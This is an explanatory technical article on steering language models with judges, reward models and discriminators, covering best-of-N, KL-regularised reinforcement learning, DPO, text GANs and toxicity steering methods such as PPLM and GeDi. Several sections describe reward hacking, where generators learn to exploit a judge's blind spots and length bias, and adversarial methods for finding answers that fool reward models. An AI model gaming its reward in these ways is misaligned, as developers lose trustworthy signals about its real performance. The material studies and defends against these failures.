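# Using a language model's own judgements as a reward or filter: how the feedback loops work and how they fail

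## How one model's score steers another model's output

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers to the same question vary in quality from one attempt to another. Developers often have a model score the answers, then use the scores to decide which answer a user sees or which answers the model learns to give. The scorer may be a separate model or the same model under different instructions. The model that writes is called the *generator* (or the *policy*, in reinforcement learning), and the model that scores is called the *judge*. The judge's number is a *proxy score*, a substitute for a *true score* that nobody can measure at the necessary scale, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a reply would help the person who asked.

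Cost is the main reason for using a model here, since a training run can produce many thousands of answers. Lambert (2025), in the continually revised textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that as of 2026 a human judgement between two answers costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while the same judgement from a leading model costs under a cent. Expert grading costs far more. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of human work to grade, step by step, 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, or about two and a half hours per solution.

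The other reason is that checking can be easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual cases (recognising a name is easier than recalling it), computational ones (checking a completed puzzle is quicker than solving it) and aesthetic ones (readers can prefer prose they couldn't write). They tested the factual case by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on stock prices and basketball scores. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one too.

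Checking is not always easy, either. Pandit and colleagues tried 29 judges on their graded solutions, and the weaker ones marked nearly every step correct. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. One such bias is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones from elsewhere. Random errors tend to average out over many labels, but a generator can learn to produce whatever a consistent error rewards.

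### Where the score enters

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, given everything before. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model defines a probability distribution over every possible answer, and each attempt is one draw from it. For example, if a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.9 and then gives a full stop 0.8, the answer "Paris." has probability 0.72, and the other 0.28 is spread over all other answers. The judge's scores reshape this distribution.

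*Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field by Wu (2025), lists judges that return a number, judges that write a critique, and judges that pick the better of two answers. Some judges are models built for the purpose. A *reward model* learns from comparisons between answers, and a *discriminator* learns to tell two classes of text apart. Other judges are general language models with a grading prompt. A *reference-free judge* is given the question and the answer, but no correct answer to compare with.

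The score can steer the generator while it is still writing. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow an operator's standing instructions, takes the few next tokens to which the generator gives the highest probability and re-ranks them with a learned score for each. Considering only likely tokens helps keep the text fluent. Scoring is difficult, though, because the judge has to rate unfinished text.

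A judge can instead score finished answers. In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A filter discards every answer that scores below a threshold. The system can also return a critique to the generator and ask for a revision. None of these methods changes the generator, so the system must generate and score extra answers again for every new question.

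In training, the scores change the generator's *weights*, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The finished model can then answer without the judge. Training also gives the generator far more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors, because the generator adjusts to the scores over hundreds or thousands of updates.

### One formula for filters and for training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formula that covers most of these methods:

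new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x) × w(s(x, y))

Here x is the question, y an answer, s the judge's score and w a rule that turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each answer's new probability is its old probability times its weight, divided by the sum of these products over all answers so that the probabilities add up to one. Song and colleagues call the resulting gain in average true score the generation-verification gap. If the score is only the model's own confidence, the formula concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured, whether or not they are right. This is called sharpening.

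The simplest case is a hard filter, which gives an answer a weight of 1 if its score is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. This removes the rejected answers and keeps the accepted ones in the same proportions to one another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works through an example in which a model has five possible answers, with probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25%. Only the first three pass the filter. Their probabilities add up to 50%, so rescaling them to add up to 100% doubles each one, to 20, 44 and 36%, and the other two drop to zero.

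Best-of-N fits too, if the weight depends on rank. When no two scores tie, an answer that outscores a share H of the generator's answers gets the weight N × H^(N−1). With N = 10, an answer that outscores 90% of the others becomes almost four times as likely, and one that outscores half of them becomes about fifty times less likely.

Reinforcement learning takes more explaining. The generator writes answers, the judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the average score is the only goal, the best possible generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring text and repeats it forever. That would happen even with a perfect judge. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

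goal = average score − β × KL(new ‖ old)

*KL divergence* measures the distance moved. Draw answers from the new model, ask how many times likelier each is under the new model than under the old, take the logarithm, and average:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × log( new(y) / old(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In the five-answer example, every surviving answer became twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

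The connection with the reweighting formula takes two steps of algebra. A score s equals β × log exp(s/β), so both parts of the goal fit under one logarithm:

goal = −β × average of log( new(y) / [old(y) × exp(s/β)] )

Let Z be the sum of old(y) × exp(s/β) over all answers, and let the *target* be old(y) × exp(s/β) / Z. The goal then equals β log Z − β × KL(new ‖ target). Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the new model equals the target, so the goal is highest there. The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning is therefore given by the reweighting formula with w = exp(s/β).

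The two cases converge as β approaches zero, where the target becomes the hard filter. If accepted answers in Dymetman's example score 1 and rejected ones score 0, the accepted answers hold 73% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. The mathematics is the same wherever the score comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that one expression covers both a reward model built on human preferences and an automatic check for correctness.

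Real training can miss the target the formula describes, because a generator usually cannot reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. Dymetman argues that a small β then leads to the wrong compromise. He compares two generators, one that stays close to the filtered distribution and passes the judge 93% of the time, and another that puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and passes 98% of the time. If β is small enough, the second scores higher on the training objective. This would help explain why models trained on yes-or-no rewards often lose variety.

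### Preference pairs and DPO

Many judges never produce a number directly. They see one question with two answers and pick the better, which yields a *preference pair*. To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A reward model learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

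Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the reward model. They solved the reweighting formula for the score:

s = β × log( new(y) / old(y) ) + β × log Z

Z depends only on the question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only the generator's probabilities before and after training. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, can therefore train the generator directly. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues needed no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training. DPO still depends on a human or automated judge to choose the preferred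 answer in each pair, and the generator learns any consistent mistake in those choices.

### A hundred answers

Suppose a generator answers a hard question 100 times and 20 of the answers are right. The judge accepts 18 of the 20 right answers (90%) and 8 of the 80 wrong ones (10%). The share of wrong answers it accepts, here 10%, is its *false-positive rate*. Of the 26 accepted answers, 18 are right, so filtering with an imperfect judge raises accuracy from 20% to 69%.

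If a system submits a random accepted answer, more attempts can raise its chance of submitting a right one to 69% at most. Iyengar (2026) derives the general rule in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. With these numbers, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one answer is right, but only a 66% chance that the system submits a right one. If a second judge's mistakes were independent of the first's, only about one wrong answer in the hundred would get past both. But judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a standard set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

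Harder questions reduce the share of accepted answers that are right, even with the same judge. If only 2 answers in 100 are right, the same error rates leave about 12 accepted, and fewer than 2 of those are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to show that when a generator needs many attempts before an answer passes, that answer is more likely to be a false positive.

Suppose the generator now trains on the accepted answers, and the 8 wrong ones share a habit, such as stating a difficult step with confidence and skipping its proof. The generator picks up the habit. It still gets 20 answers right in 100, but its wrong answers now pass 60% of the time, so the filter accepts 48 wrong answers along with the 18 right ones. Only 27% of the accepted answers are right, down from 69% before the training. A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it rise from 26% to 66%,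 even though the generator is no better at the task.

This is *reward hacking*, in which the generator raises the proxy score in ways that do not raise the true score. If the number of right answers had fallen as training raised the pass rate, this would be called overoptimisation. The judge's standards stayed the same throughout, but its 10% false-positive rate depended on a kind of wrong answer that the generator stopped writing.

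### Frozen judges, co-trained judges and drift

A *frozen* judge keeps the same weights while the generator trains. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for chemistry models, freezes its judge because a changing one would give the generator a moving target, and because a fixed one makes it easier to tell where an improvement came from. The example shows the drawback of freezing the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training pushes the generator towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

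How soon that happens varies, even with a single judge. A judge that ranks answers well can still produce a score that works poorly as a reward. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen judge kept separating right answers from wrong ones equally well over 310 training steps in the runs that stayed healthy. Runs that used its raw continuous score as the reward did very well at first, and one reached 29.2% on a 2026 mathematics competition, against 25.0% for training with an answer key. All of them later declined as the generator exploited the judge's remaining length bias.

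A *co-trained* judge is trained alongside the generator on the generator's latest outputs, so it has a chance to catch new tricks. Wang and colleagues warn that without outside evidence such as human labels, the two can settle on the same shortcuts, and the judge then approves exactly what the generator has learned to do. If the two share one set of weights, training the judge also changes how the model writes. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains one set of added weights both to write programs and to compare them, with each comparison given as a single token. Mixing these tasks can pull the model away from its normal way of writing code, so that training reward rises with no gain on unseen problems. The study tracks program length and the KL divergence from the original model to detect this.

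*Drift* is the loss of meaning in a judge's scores, either because the generator's outputs have changed or because retraining has changed the judge. It often accompanies reward hacking, as in the example where the false-positive rate rose from 10% to 60%, but it can also occur alone. If retraining makes a judge more lenient, so that it passes 66 of the original 100 answers instead of 26, the score has drifted even though the generator has not changed. Drift can also make scores too low, when the generator's answers improve in a style that the judge underrates.

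Developers can check whether the judge has changed by keeping some old answers and scoring them again. If the old answers' scores have moved, the judge has changed. If they hold steady while new answers score higher, a person still has to check a sample of the new answers, because scores can rise either when the answers improve or when the model learns to exploit the judge.

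## Adversarial text generation: training a discriminator against the generator

In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a discriminator learns to tell real examples from generated ones while the generator learns to fool it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and it soon produced realistic images. Many groups then tried it on text, hoping to fix a weakness of ordinary *likelihood training*, in which a language model learns to give high probability to each next word of real text. During training, the model always predicts the next word from human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own words. One odd word can therefore lead it into sentences unlike any in its training data.

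### The two-player objective

The discriminator D reads a text x and returns the probability that it is real. The two models push one quantity in opposite directions, which de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, write as:

min over generator, max over discriminator: (average of log D(x) over real texts) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated texts)

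The sum is highest when real texts score near 1 and generated texts near 0, so the discriminator's updates raise it and the generator's updates lower it. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is:

D(x) = real(x) / (real(x) + generated(x))

Here real(x) and generated(x) are the probabilities of x in real text and in the generator's output. A sentence twice as common in real text as in the generator's output scores 2/3. If the generator matched real text exactly, every sentence would score 1/2 and the discriminator could only guess.

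### Why words block the gradient

An image generator outputs pixel values, and the discriminator's score changes smoothly as they change. This makes it possible to compute a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust each pixel, and through the pixels each of the generator's weights, to improve the score. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* why this fails for text. If the generator has written "cat", no word lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", so a gradient that calls for a slight change to the output is useless.

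Their solution was to treat the discriminator's output as a reward in reinforcement learning:

weight update ∝ average over generated texts of D(x) × gradient of log P(x)

P(x) is the probability the generator assigns to the text, and it changes smoothly with the generator's weights. The gradient no longer has to pass through the discriminator, because D(x) is a number that sets how strongly each update raises that probability.

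SeqGAN's discriminator could score only finished sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore scored a word in the middle of a sentence by having the generator complete the sentence several times from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores. If three completions after "The cat sat" scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the reward for "sat" would be 0.6. They first trained the generator with maximum likelihood, then alternated between updating it with these rewards and retraining the discriminator on the generator's latest output.

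### Mode collapse

Suppose real text is half weather reports and half football results, and the generator starts with the same mix. By chance, the discriminator scores weather at 0.52 and football at 0.48. The generator can then maximize its average score by writing only about the weather. This is *mode collapse*, in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in its training data.

Retraining the discriminator should correct the mistake. Weather now makes up half of real text and all generated text, so its ideal score falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, while football's rises to 1. But reinforcement learning rewards only what the generator writes, so a generator that never writes about football never receives the higher score. If it produces a few football results, it may switch to football entirely, and the cycle starts again.

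Early tests missed this problem because they scored sentences one at a time. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues note in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that a model could get a perfect score on SeqGAN's real-text benchmark by repeating one good sentence. The benchmark used BLEU, which here measures how many of the short word sequences in the generated text also occur in a reference collection.

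### Quality and diversity across temperatures

Any language model can trade variety for quality by lowering its *temperature*, a setting T that raises each next-word probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% become about 78, 20 and 2%. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely word. In Caccia and colleagues' examples, a news model at T = 0 wrote the same sentence about a company's shares every time, while at T = 2 its grammar broke down.

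A GAN might therefore look better than an ordinary language model only because it behaves like that model sampled at a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task where a fixed network supplies the "real" text, so the exact probability that network assigns to any generated sentence is known. On a scale where lower is better, SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and LeakGAN, a successor, 7.04. A likelihood-trained model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 but 5.50 at 0.4. Near zero it reached 4.58 by producing the same sequence repeatedly, so quality scores alone could not show which model was better.

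They then measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures, and likelihood training beat every reinforcement-learning GAN they considered across the whole range. On news sentences, LeakGAN had a BLEU score of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU of 0.51. Self-BLEU measures how much the generated sentences overlap with one another, so lower is better. The likelihood-trained model at temperature 0.8 was better on both, with scores of 0.32 and 0.41. It also received less tuning than their own GAN, since they tried 50 configurations of it and 300 of the GAN.

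The variety of the GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs were first trained at length on likelihood and then given very small adversarial updates, so adversarial training changed them little. Much of the apparent gain in quality may have come from the reduced variety, which lowering the sampling temperature would have achieved with less computation.

### Training a GAN from scratch

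De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested whether a text GAN could work without likelihood training first. Early in such a run, the generator writes near-random words and a discriminator that sees whole sentences rejects everything, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The discriminator in their system, ScratchGAN, scored the text after every word and converted each score D into a reward of 2D − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. They also averaged each update over a much larger batch of sentences, which steadied the noisy reinforcement-learning signal and brought the biggest improvement. They used standard techniques to keep the discriminator from memorising its training text.

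ScratchGAN's training was stable, with no collapse in 50 runs from different random starts. On a measure of the distance between generated and real news sentences, where lower is better, it scored 0.015, against 0.084 for an earlier word-by-word GAN without likelihood training. On Wikipedia text it did slightly better than a likelihood-trained model by the same measure. It did worse on *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts real text. ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, against 42 for the likelihood-trained model. Likelihood training optimises perplexity directly, so this test favours it, but ScratchGAN's sentences were also less consistent locally.

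Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, then reported the first text GAN to beat likelihood training over the whole quality–diversity curve. They found that discriminators did surprisingly badly on text sampled at a different temperature from their training data. One trained on a summariser's output at temperature 1 assigned human summaries an average 79% probability of being human, and assigned the same summariser's temperature 0 output 76%, so it barely distinguished the generator's most typical writing from human text. They therefore trained both models on low-temperature samples, correcting mathematically for the changed sampling. The gains were modest. On a question-writing task, a larger model's BLEU score rose from 22.68 to 23.05, and that model too had started from likelihood training.

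### Folding the discriminator into the generator

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argue that text GANs take a detour. Let f(x) be a discriminator's suspicion that x is generated, from 0 to 1, and let its *advantage* a be its average suspicion of generated text minus its average suspicion of real text. The generator can then use the discriminator directly:

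new(x) = old(x) × exp(−a × f(x)) / Z

This is the reweighting formula again, in which texts the discriminator rates as more likely to be generated get less weight and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that the reweighting raises the average log-probability of the real training texts by at least a²/2, where a is the discriminator's advantage. Suppose a discriminator flags 30% of generated texts and 10% of real ones, so a is 0.2. Multiplying each flagged text's weight by 0.82 and then rescaling makes flagged texts about 13% less likely than before and all others about 6% more likely. The average log-probability of real text rises by 0.036, above the guaranteed 0.02.

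The normalizing constant Z is impractical to compute over every possible text, so the full algorithm works one word at a time. The discriminator compares the real next word with one the generator proposes, and the generator lowers the probability of words the discriminator flags as generated. Each round raises the likelihood of the training text by a guaranteed minimum, so the process must end with a generator whose text the available discriminators can barely tell from real text. If a neural discriminator can still tell them apart, a larger network containing both the generator and the discriminator would assign the training text a higher likelihood, so developers might as well train a larger model by likelihood from the start.

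The argument applies only if the generator's probabilities can be computed, which is easy for ordinary language models and often hard for image generators. The generator and discriminator must also be similarly powerful, so that the generator can learn whatever the discriminator detects. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with a model of human ages that assigns equal probability to every age from 0 to some maximum. Maximum-likelihood training sets that maximum to the age of the oldest living person, 119 at the time, because any lower maximum would give that person's age zero probability. About 17% of the ages the model generates are then over 100, which a discriminator would detect immediately. A lower maximum would produce more realistic ages, but no maximum can make very old ages rare but still possible.

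The guarantee also concerns the training texts themselves. A discriminator that memorised them would have a large advantage, and a generator trained to remove that advantage would learn to memorise them too. The argument also applies only to imitating existing text. Developers who want better answers than the ones they have collected often maximise a reward model's score instead. In that setting, an adversary can be used to find the reward model's mistakes before the generator does.

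### Attacking reward models and retraining them

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to fool a reward model. The generator received a higher reward when the target model scored an answer highly and a second reward model scored it low, on the theory that such disagreement indicates unusual, poor answers. Human raters confirmed that in 79 to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models, the target model scored the worse answer higher. One model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

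The team added about 1,000 of these failures to the reward model's training data, each paired with a normal answer marked as better, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Generators trained against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In a simulated setting, their best performance rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the ordinary pipeline. Adding many more attacks made results worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The procedure also can't find an answer that fools both reward models.

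*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own errors. A generator trained to give preferred answers writes one word at a time, choosing among its five most likely next words to steer the answer towards a low score from the reward model. The result should be a good answer that the reward model scores too low. A second generator, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model scores too high. REFORM keeps the cases that do reverse the ranking and adds them to the reward model's training data, with the good answer marked as better.

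The searches started from only 5% of the original pairs. On one dataset, they enlarged the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then tested the retrained models on answers altered with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. They reported an average robustness gain of 35 to 45%, although resistance to capital letters fell slightly. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, these drops are about three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from chance.

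Keeping the original data mattered a great deal. Training the existing reward model further on the failures alone cut its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely above chance. Both methods also infer which answer is better from how it was produced, so an attack that gets this wrong can teach the reward model a new error unless a person checks the label.

### What a moving judge fixes and what it destabilises

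These hardened reward models change between rounds but stay frozen while a generator trains. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares a frozen discriminator with one trained alongside the generator. The generator is a small student model that learns from a larger teacher's written answers without seeing the teacher's probabilities, a method called *black-box distillation*. With the frozen discriminator, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were unlike the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was trained alongside the student.

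But retraining the discriminator on only the student's latest answers can make it forget how to detect earlier faults. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that switches from invented facts to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator is then no longer trained on invented facts, so it may lose the ability to penalise them by the time the student produces them again.

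The rewards can also change too much when the student's behaviour swings temporarily. Training the discriminator partly on answers from earlier versions of the student reduces this effect. The discriminator's ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability of giving it and the student's. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The gap between the ideal scores for A and B is then log 16, or 2.77. If half the student answers used in training come from earlier versions that gave A and B equally often, A still scores higher, but the gap falls to 2.01.

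Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons, while the student still learned only from fresh answers. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher and two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this mix improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training the discriminator on fresh comparisons alone. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training, compared with six times when it saw only fresh comparisons.

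Earlier experiments with old examples were less encouraging. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saw no gain from training against past versions of ScratchGAN's generator and discriminator. Scialom and colleagues mixed 1% of older samples into their discriminator's training data, but removing them barely changed the results. The larger share of old examples in the later work may explain the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

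Even when the discriminator trains stably, its score is a poor measure of progress, because the generator's score may not rise if both models improve at the same rate. Ma and colleagues therefore measured their gains with three separate judges that played no part in the training.

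## Steering word choice with a classifier, and what toxicity filters removed

A discriminator can also steer a generator that has finished training. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups did this to control the topic, tone or *toxicity* of text from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Toxic language includes insults, threats, slurs and anything else likely to drive people out of a conversation. GPT-2 had learned toxic language from web pages, and retraining a large model to remove each unwanted trait was expensive.

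The approach rests on Bayes' rule. If a is a desired attribute, such as being harmless, then for any text x:

P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)

This is the reweighting formula with the discriminator's probability, P(a | x), as the weight. A generator writes one word at a time, so the rule has to work word by word:

P(next word | text so far, a) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(a | text so far and next word)

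The last factor is hard to compute because the discriminator has to assess an unfinished text, and there may be 20,000 or more candidates for the next word.

### PPLM: changing the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, avoided scoring the candidates one by one. GPT-2 stores a set of numbers, its *hidden states*, for every word so far, and its next-word probabilities depend on the earlier text only through them. Their method, PPLM, changes these numbers before each new word:

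1. The discriminator estimates from the hidden states how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. PPLM computes the gradient of that estimate and moves the hidden states a short way in the direction that raises it. It usually repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. GPT-2 recalculates its next-word probabilities from the altered states and draws a word.

The gradient can pass through hidden states because, unlike a choice of words, they vary continuously. The discriminator can be very small. One version was a single layer with about 1,000 weights per attribute, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model it steered. Another was a list of topic words.

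Without constraints, the updates soon produce unrealistic text that the discriminator still scores highly, which Dathathri and colleagues call "fooling examples". PPLM therefore penalises the KL divergence between the altered and original next-word probabilities. It also draws each word from a blend of the two distributions, which keeps the text close to what GPT-2 would normally write.

Human raters found 11% of ordinary GPT-2 samples to be on a requested topic. Picking the best of several samples raised this to 16%, and PPLM's updates raised it to 47%. When the goal was a positive or negative tone, the updates alone did no better than picking the best sample, and they cut fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Using both methods together raised the share of samples with the requested tone from 19% to 74%, with fluency at 3.29.

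The toxicity results were mixed. Phrases designed to trigger toxic text from GPT-2 did so 63.6% of the time, and PPLM reduced this to 4.6%. With ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

### GeDi: Bayes' rule over two language models

PPLM was slow because every token needed several rounds of gradient calculations. On the largest GPT-2, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured it at 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.095 seconds for their own method, GeDi, and 0.06 seconds without steering.

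GeDi's discriminator is itself a small language model, trained to write in two modes. One label at the start of the text makes it imitate harmless comments, and another makes it imitate toxic ones. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word in one pass, so two passes are enough to classify all the candidates:

P(harmless | text) = P(harmless) × P(text | harmless) / [P(harmless) × P(text | harmless) + P(toxic) × P(text | toxic)]

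Suppose the text so far is equally likely in both modes, and the two classes start out equally likely. Word A has a probability of 0.02 in harmless mode and 0.08 in toxic mode, so its class probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 0.2. Word B has 0.09 and 0.01, which gives 0.9. (The full method also adjusts for the length of the text.) GeDi then combines these class probabilities with those of the large generator in a *weighted posterior*:

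new(word) ∝ generator(word) × P(harmless | text and word)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. If the generator gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and ω is 2, the calculation is:

- A: 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028
- B: 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243

Dividing each score by their sum, 0.271, gives A a probability of about 0.10 and B about 0.90. With an exponent of 1, A's probability would have been 0.34. GeDi also removes some of the words with the lowest class probabilities before the generator picks a word.

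Krause and colleagues trained a small model as a discriminator on film reviews to control tone, then gave it the openings of book chapters to continue. When the small model wrote positive continuations itself, raters thought 61% of them resembled film reviews. When it steered GPT-2 instead, only 2% did. Steering compares the small model's positive and negative modes, which cancels whatever they have in common, including the style of a film review.

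On prompts likely to provoke aggressive text, GeDi reduced average human-rated toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Ratings of linguistic quality rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

Some attributes depend on words that have not been written yet. Whether a line of verse rhymes, for example, depends on its last word. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a discriminator to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have the attribute. To make the training data, they cut each labelled text off at every possible point and gave every fragment the label of the full text.

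At each step, FUDGE takes the generator's 200 most likely next words, adds each to the text so far, and uses the discriminator to estimate the chance that the completed text will have the attribute. It multiplies these chances by the generator's probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, FUDGE wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which left the tenth for "clear".

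Yang and Klein tested FUDGE and PPLM on completing Shakespeare's couplets. The second line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time and PPLM never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and old pronunciations. In a test of topic control, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic. FUDGE uses only the generator's output probabilities, so it also works when a developer has no access to its hidden states.

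Pushing a translation too hard toward one attribute can make it worse in other ways. In one test, a separate model that rewrote English translations in a formal style scored 0.97 out of 1 for formality, but the translations' overlap with good reference versions fell by more than half. FUDGE raised formality only from 0.41 to 0.48 but kept the overlap intact.

### Self-debiasing: the generator as its own discriminator

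Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used the language model itself to judge text instead of a separate discriminator. They showed the model a text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 73% of the time, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 was right 87% of the time.

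"Right" here meant agreeing with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text from 0 to 1. Perspective itself only approximated human opinion. Its toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings in an earlier study, about the same as their correlation with GPT-2's self-diagnosis.

To steer the output, Schick and colleagues ran the generator twice at each step, once normally and once after a sentence announcing that the text contained something toxic. Words that became more likely after the announcement were suspect:

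Δ = P(word | normal prompt) − P(word | prompt announcing toxicity)

A word with Δ of zero or more keeps its full weight. Otherwise its weight is exp(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. For example, a word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 has a Δ of −0.05, so at λ = 50 it keeps about 8% of its weight. Asking directly for text that is *not* toxic should work less well, because models of that period often handled negation poorly, and because people rarely say that a text is not racist unless it has something to do with race.

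The strongest setting cut the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic from 69% to 31%, on 100 prompts from a set that tends to provoke toxicity. Human raters judged far fewer continuations toxic, but the share fell by a similar proportion, from 39% to 20%. They also found the steered text slightly more fluent. However, the method often suppressed harmless words, and Perspective also scored harmless text as toxic, giving 79% to a matter-of-fact instruction to put a semen sample in a glass tube.

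### Three ways to filter one model

The developers of PPLM, GeDi and self-debiasing all reported less toxicity, and human raters saw no loss of quality with GeDi or self-debiasing. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, looked harder at the cost. The team, at DeepMind, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three interventions separately and together:

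- **Training filter.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22% of the documents.
- **Output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, the system returned the one with the lowest score.
- **PPLM.** A toxicity discriminator steered the hidden states as described above.

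The output filter used a separate classifier, based on the language model BERT, so that Perspective would not be scoring text it had already selected. The BERT classifier was trained on a different set of online comments and was 96.8% accurate on held-out examples.

For the automatic test, each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The training filter is the strictest one.

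| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Training filter (0.05) | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

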